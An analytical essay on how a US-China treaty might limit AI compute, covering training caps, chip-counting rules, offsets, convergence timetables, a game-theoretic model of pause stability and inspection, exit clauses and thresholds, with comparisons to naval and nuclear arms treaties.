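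An equal cap on the size of each training run does not limit how much compute either country has. If the largest permitted run used 5 units, the United States could carry out 15 such runs at once and China three. Inspectors would have to make sure that neither country split a forbidden run into several permitted ones and combined the results.

### Freedom to mix training and serving users

The same chips can train a model or serve its users. A treaty could therefore set a high limit on each country's total compute and a much lower sublimit on training, as SALT II did for missiles with several warheads.

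Suppose each country may use at most 10 units for training and may use the rest however it likes. The United States would have 65 units left to serve users and China would have 5, so the American advantage in serving users would grow to 13 to 1. This is a better deal for both countries than most of the alternatives, because the United States would keep the commercial value of its chips and China would face a rival with no more training compute than its own.

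A country could break the sublimit without building anything. If both countries switched every chip to training, the ratio would return to 75 to 15. Now that New START has expired, the United States could similarly add warheads to its existing missiles, if they have room. China would know that the United States already had another 65 units in place that the training limit kept it from using for training.

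Inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as count them. Checking their use may be getting harder because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers train it on the results. Much of that work is running the model, which is also what happens when it serves users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes estimates of how much compute leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models), separately from how much they own, but such outside estimates could not prove a violation.

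### What counts as one chip

A treaty that lets each country choose its own mix of chips needs a rule for counting them. Nvidia is expected to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026 and Huawei 1.5 million, a ratio of about 4 to 1. Measured in H100-equivalents, the ratio is about 26 to 1. An equal ceiling on the number of chips would therefore favour the country with better chips, much as the SALT limits on launchers favoured the country with bigger missiles.

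H100-equivalents measure a chip's arithmetic speed but not its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it moves data in and out of memory. Bandwidth matters most when the chip serves users. Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the arithmetic speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but only twice its bandwidth. If every American chip were a B300 and every Chinese chip a 950DT, an American lead of 75 to 15 in arithmetic speed, or 5 to 1, would shrink to about 1.5 to 1 in bandwidth.

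China's purchases of Nvidia's H20, a chip with ample memory but low speed, show the problem. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet it argues that an H20 may be better than an H100 at serving users. Under a ceiling in H100-equivalents, China could own nearly seven H20s for each H100 it gave up. New START similarly undercounted the weapons carried by bombers.

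Official specifications can also overstate performance. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reports that Huawei's 910C has 80 percent of the rated processing power of Nvidia's H200 but delivers only 60 percent of the performance, a finding he attributes to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. (Elsewhere he gives the 60 percent figure relative to the H100.) If all of China's 15 units had this shortfall, they would be worth about 11. But better software could recover some of the difference without new chips, so a discount agreed at signing could soon be too large.

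Each government's preferred conversion rate would depend on the treaty. Under an equal ceiling, China would want its chips to count for little so it could own more of them. If the treaty instead divided future chips according to present holdings, China would want them to count for a lot. The negotiators should probably settle the conversion rate before they discuss the limits, although both sides would find it hard to agree to a rate without knowing how it would be used.

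The rate would also need regular revision. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold. A country at its limit could keep replacing old chips with ones that did more useful work per counted unit. Separate limits on arithmetic and memory bandwidth would prevent some of this but would complicate the treaty.

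### Chips, electricity and models as offsets

China might accept a lower ceiling in exchange for something else, as Japan did in 1922. Suppose China agreed to a limit of 45 units against the American 75, the same 60 percent that Japan accepted for battleships. If the United States also promised to sell China 10 units a year, China could reach 45 in three years through purchases alone.

Chip sales to China could change the balance a great deal. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 with no exports or smuggling, but less than four times as much if Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a version, made for China, of a newer Nvidia chip. If other American companies also sold comparable chips, China could obtain slightly more new compute than the United States.

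In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the older H200 chip to China. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, and he uses this to argue against the sales. If he is right, H200 sales would probably also be a valuable offer for the United States to make in treaty negotiations.

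Inspectors would have to confirm that the promised chips arrived and went to permitted buyers. If the United States later stopped selling, China would keep the chips it had received, whereas Washington could take back the sanctions relief it gave under the Iran deal. But if China had cut its own chip production, it would struggle to replace those chips as they aged. China has already blocked imports of the H20 chip. McGuire thinks this was probably a tactic to get better chips, though Beijing may also have wanted to protect Huawei's market.

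Electricity is one of the few things China could offer in return. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter export controls, lists abundant and cheap energy among the strengths of Chinese AI developers. Since power can't be sent across the Pacific, China would have to sell batteries and grid equipment or host American-owned chips. If the United States moved 10 of its units to China, it would get cheap power, but China could seize them and change the split from 75 and 15 to 65 and 25. Equipment sales look much more realistic.

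Access to American AI models would be cheaper to provide than chips, because Chinese users would not need their own hardware. It would also be easier to withdraw. Anthropic wants to restrict such access to stop Chinese developers from training on American models' answers. The company competes with those developers, but the risk is real. China would worry that a future American president could cut off the service overnight. The United States would worry that by then Chinese companies would have learned enough from the models to do without them.

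Offsets suit compute fairly well because the two countries want different things. Chips already delivered are the most reliable offset, but they are also the hardest to defend in Washington, where critics could say that the treaty had traded away the American lead.

### A promise to share or to converge

The United States could keep its lead for now and promise China a share of the benefits, or equality later. If it reserved 10 of its 75 units for Chinese users, the United States could use 65 units and China 25, though they would still own 75 and 15. China could check whether it was getting the capacity, but it would depend on American companies to keep providing it.

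A treaty could promise equality on a timetable. With the American ceiling fixed at 75, China's could start at 15 and rise by 12 a year, reaching 75 after five years. Both sides could verify each increase and identify any missed step. A pledge to "pursue" a fairer distribution, in the style of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would be much easier to sign, but nobody could show that the United States had broken it.

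The vague version is unlikely to work with China, which wants more compute and is trying to build the industry to supply it. In that respect, China is more like Japan in 1934 than like most non-nuclear states. The timetable would be more credible in Beijing, but it would give opponents in the United States a date to attack, as the end dates in the Iran deal did.

### A pause that gets harder to keep

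A limit on training might become less stable over time even if both countries obeyed it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop improving their AI while their chip stocks keep growing.

The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up the leader's methods. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of its progress at the start but fades as the gap closes. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

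Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. If the follower obeys the pause for two years and then starts to cheat, it has 16 times as many chips as at the start and can do research four times as fast. It would then catch up in 5.7 months. The gap between the countries' AI systems would look the same as on the first day of the pause, but the leader would have less than half as long to respond as it would have had then.

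The model then asks how much monitoring it would take to deter cheating. It gives each country 2.5 points if both pause, 3.2 if it gets away with a secret advance, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other pulls ahead. A country caught in time ends up in the race. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w

where m is the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme, in findings per month, and w is the number of months in which the other country can still respond. The logarithm is about 0.383. With 12 months to respond, m must be at least 0.032, which gives inspectors a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to make cheating a bad bet, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

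Each country loses 27m points to monitoring, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 points it gains by pausing instead of racing. So m can't exceed 0.056, and the agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months after 18.9 months.

| Case | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|---|
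| Main example | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 12.0 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | 12.0 | Never |
| Follower stronger in its own research, with less diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Follower with the leader's compute and no diffusion | 4.4 | Never |

Giving the follower as much compute as the leader cuts its catch-up time from 12.0 months to 4.4, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring at the original cost, but at half the cost an agreement could at least start. This case also removes diffusion, so a follower that could still learn from the leader would catch up even faster.

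This makes an equal ceiling awkward. As China filled its allowance of 75 units, its stock would grow fivefold and, on Gan's square-root assumption, its own research would run about 2.2 times as fast. The United States would therefore need more inspections as China approached equality. Freezing stocks at 75 units for the United States and 15 for China would avoid this, because the response time shortens as stocks grow, but China would have to accept its lower position.

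Inequality can also weaken an agreement in the model. If the leader could expect 55 percent of the control over AI after a race, instead of half, the follower would gain less from the pause, and the agreement would work only until month 10.8. By the same logic, a share of the benefits could make China less tempted to cheat, although Gan doesn't model such a transfer. Offering model access has a drawback if it makes American methods easier to copy, because that would shorten the follower's catch-up time. In the model, halving diffusion lengthens that time to 14.9 months.

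In the model, requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research helps. The follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate. If inspectors could confirm that both countries met the requirement, the agreement would work until month 25.5. The wording would be the same for both, but the follower would have to change more.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, so none of these dates is a forecast. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, even though its numbers imply that a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would still reach the highest level of AI first. When Gan uses the much higher risks of catastrophe from the underlying scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The general mechanism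 is more plausible than any of the specific dates. If chips pile up during a pause, a country that breaks the pause later can move faster.

### When the limits should end

That mechanism is a reason to review an agreement early, but it doesn't settle what should happen at the review. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed how eight sets of treaties, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, handle exit. None listed conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly covered states that wanted to leave before then.

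The survey wrongly dates Japan's notice under the Washington Naval Treaty to the end of a 24-year period, but Japan gave notice in 1934, after 12 years. The survey also gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months instead of three. These errors don't affect the finding about exit conditions, but they weaken Finke's use of the naval treaty as an example of success without an emergency exit clause.

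Finke imagines a treaty between China and the members of NATO that caps training compute and lets the parties raise the cap in steps as AI becomes safer to develop. He judges possible conditions for raising it by how well they track the danger, how easy they are to verify, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them. A fixed date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but the danger may not have passed by then. Progress in safety research and preparedness would track the danger better, but experts do not agree on how to measure it. A period without AI accidents is easier to observe, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an accident.

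Finke proposes that the limits take effect before the parties settle the question. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took roughly that long, so the parties could still react if an outside country began to catch up.

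This is a sunset clause, because the limits would end unless the two countries agreed to extend them. It would favour the country that could expand faster afterwards. Under the equal ceiling of 75, China could have reached parity in month 28 and held it for almost three years. After month 60, Nvidia's much larger output would let the United States pull ahead again unless China had built up its own industry or could buy American chips. China would therefore have more reason than the United States to want an extension.

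A review clause that kept the limits in place would protect China from this, but under a freeze at 75 and 15 the same clause would protect the American lead. A review every five years, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would be too slow, because a stock that doubled yearly would grow 32-fold between meetings. Annual reviews would be better, perhaps with an automatic short extension so that one failed meeting did not end the agreement. End dates are easier to apply to compute than most of the designs, as long as the negotiators accept that the date will favour one side.

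### Thresholds and cheaper algorithms

A universal threshold could help China without naming it. Suppose any country with more than 30 units of compute had to stop adding to its stock, while every other country could build up to 30. China could double its stock, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute would settle at 2.5 to 1. France and Brazil would have the same right to grow, so a Chinese official would not have to defend a special exemption. An American official could point out that the treaty limited China's growth, as the Montreal Protocol did and Kyoto did not.

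The measure used to divide compute would matter as much as it did for the ozone treaty. Dividing the two countries' 90 units by population would give the United States about 18 and China 72, and Washington would refuse. A threshold between the two existing stocks is more realistic, though senators might still see it as permission for China to grow while the United States could not. Inspectors would also have to watch many more countries, because companies could spread their chips among those below the threshold.

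A threshold on training compute has a different weakness because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now could match the capability of a 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP run today.

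Limits on compute might slow this progress too, since researchers need chips for their experiments. To test this, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, catalogued 36 innovations used in training two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how much compute the experiments in each original paper used, then checked which innovations would have fit under various caps. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no total compute, although some of these required many chips at once for testing.

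These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the researchers probably used more compute than Barnett counted. His sample also excludes the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google. But researchers working under a cap would have tried to use less compute. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

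Anthropic disagrees about the value of compute for research, arguing that more chips allow more experiments and therefore more discoveries. Both views could be right, because many innovations may be possible with a few chips even if a country with five times as many chips finds them sooner. Barnett's catalogue shows how much compute each successful idea took, but not how many ideas more compute would have produced.

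Caps may also matter more in future. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett calculates that the typical one would need 10^24 FLOP by 2028 if the trend continued. MIRI's proposed limit is the same figure, although it applies to a single run and Barnett's total covers all the experiments in a paper. For now, a treaty that capped compute near present holdings would leave both countries free to improve their methods. An equal threshold would need to fall over time to keep its effect, and the governments that would have to agree to lower it might each expect to benefit from letting it weaken.

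### How chips differ from warships and warheads

Arms control treaties could keep the same limits for years because navies and missile forces changed slowly. In 1922 the naval powers stopped nearly all construction of capital ships for ten years. But the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months, according to Epoch. If the American stock tripled and the Chinese stock doubled during a year of talks, 75 and 15 would become 225 and 30, and a freeze would lock in a lead of 7.5 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. Negotiators could remove the incentive to delay by setting the baseline at a date before the talks began. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff fell after its talks had begun but before any state could sign.

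Most warheads sit unused, so destroying them does little economic harm. AI chips, by contrast, earn money every day, and Epoch notes that much of the world's stock is not used by the leading AI developers. Under an equal ceiling of 45 units, the United States would have to switch off 30 of its units, many of them serving ordinary businesses. Deep cuts like those in the INF Treaty are therefore a poor model, and limits on growth or training seem much easier to accept.

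The chips also belong mainly to private companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. If the United States accepted a ceiling of 75, it would have to divide those units among companies that each wanted more, and all of them would lobby Congress. The ozone treaty is a closer precedent than any missile treaty because it too restricted private industry. But the main producers of ozone-depleting chemicals were already developing substitutes, while AI companies have no substitute for compute.

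Inspectors would have some help from outside tracking. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the group tracked 44 percent of global AI compute, across 86 sites, in September 2026. Large data centres are hard to hide, but the United States and China could still easily dispute the starting totals because the other 56 percent was not covered.

Compute is also unusual in that a country can use it without having it on its territory. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on American chips in Southeast Asia. US export law allowed this in May 2026 because it covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Suppose 5 of the 75 American-owned units are in Malaysia and Chinese companies rent them.

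| How the treaty counts chips | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By owner | 75 | 15 | 5:1 |
| By location | 70 | 15 | 4.7:1 |
| By user | 70 | 20 | 3.5:1 |

A limit on the chips each country owns would let China rent as much compute as it liked, and a limit on the chips inside each country would let either one move its chips to Malaysia. The Soviet Union did something similar when it sent weapons east of the Urals before signing the CFE treaty, but moving tens of thousands of tanks and guns by train took time. A company can start using a data centre in another country as soon as it has a contract. Counting compute by who uses it would deal with this best, though it would require Malaysia to admit inspectors and cloud companies to disclose their customers.
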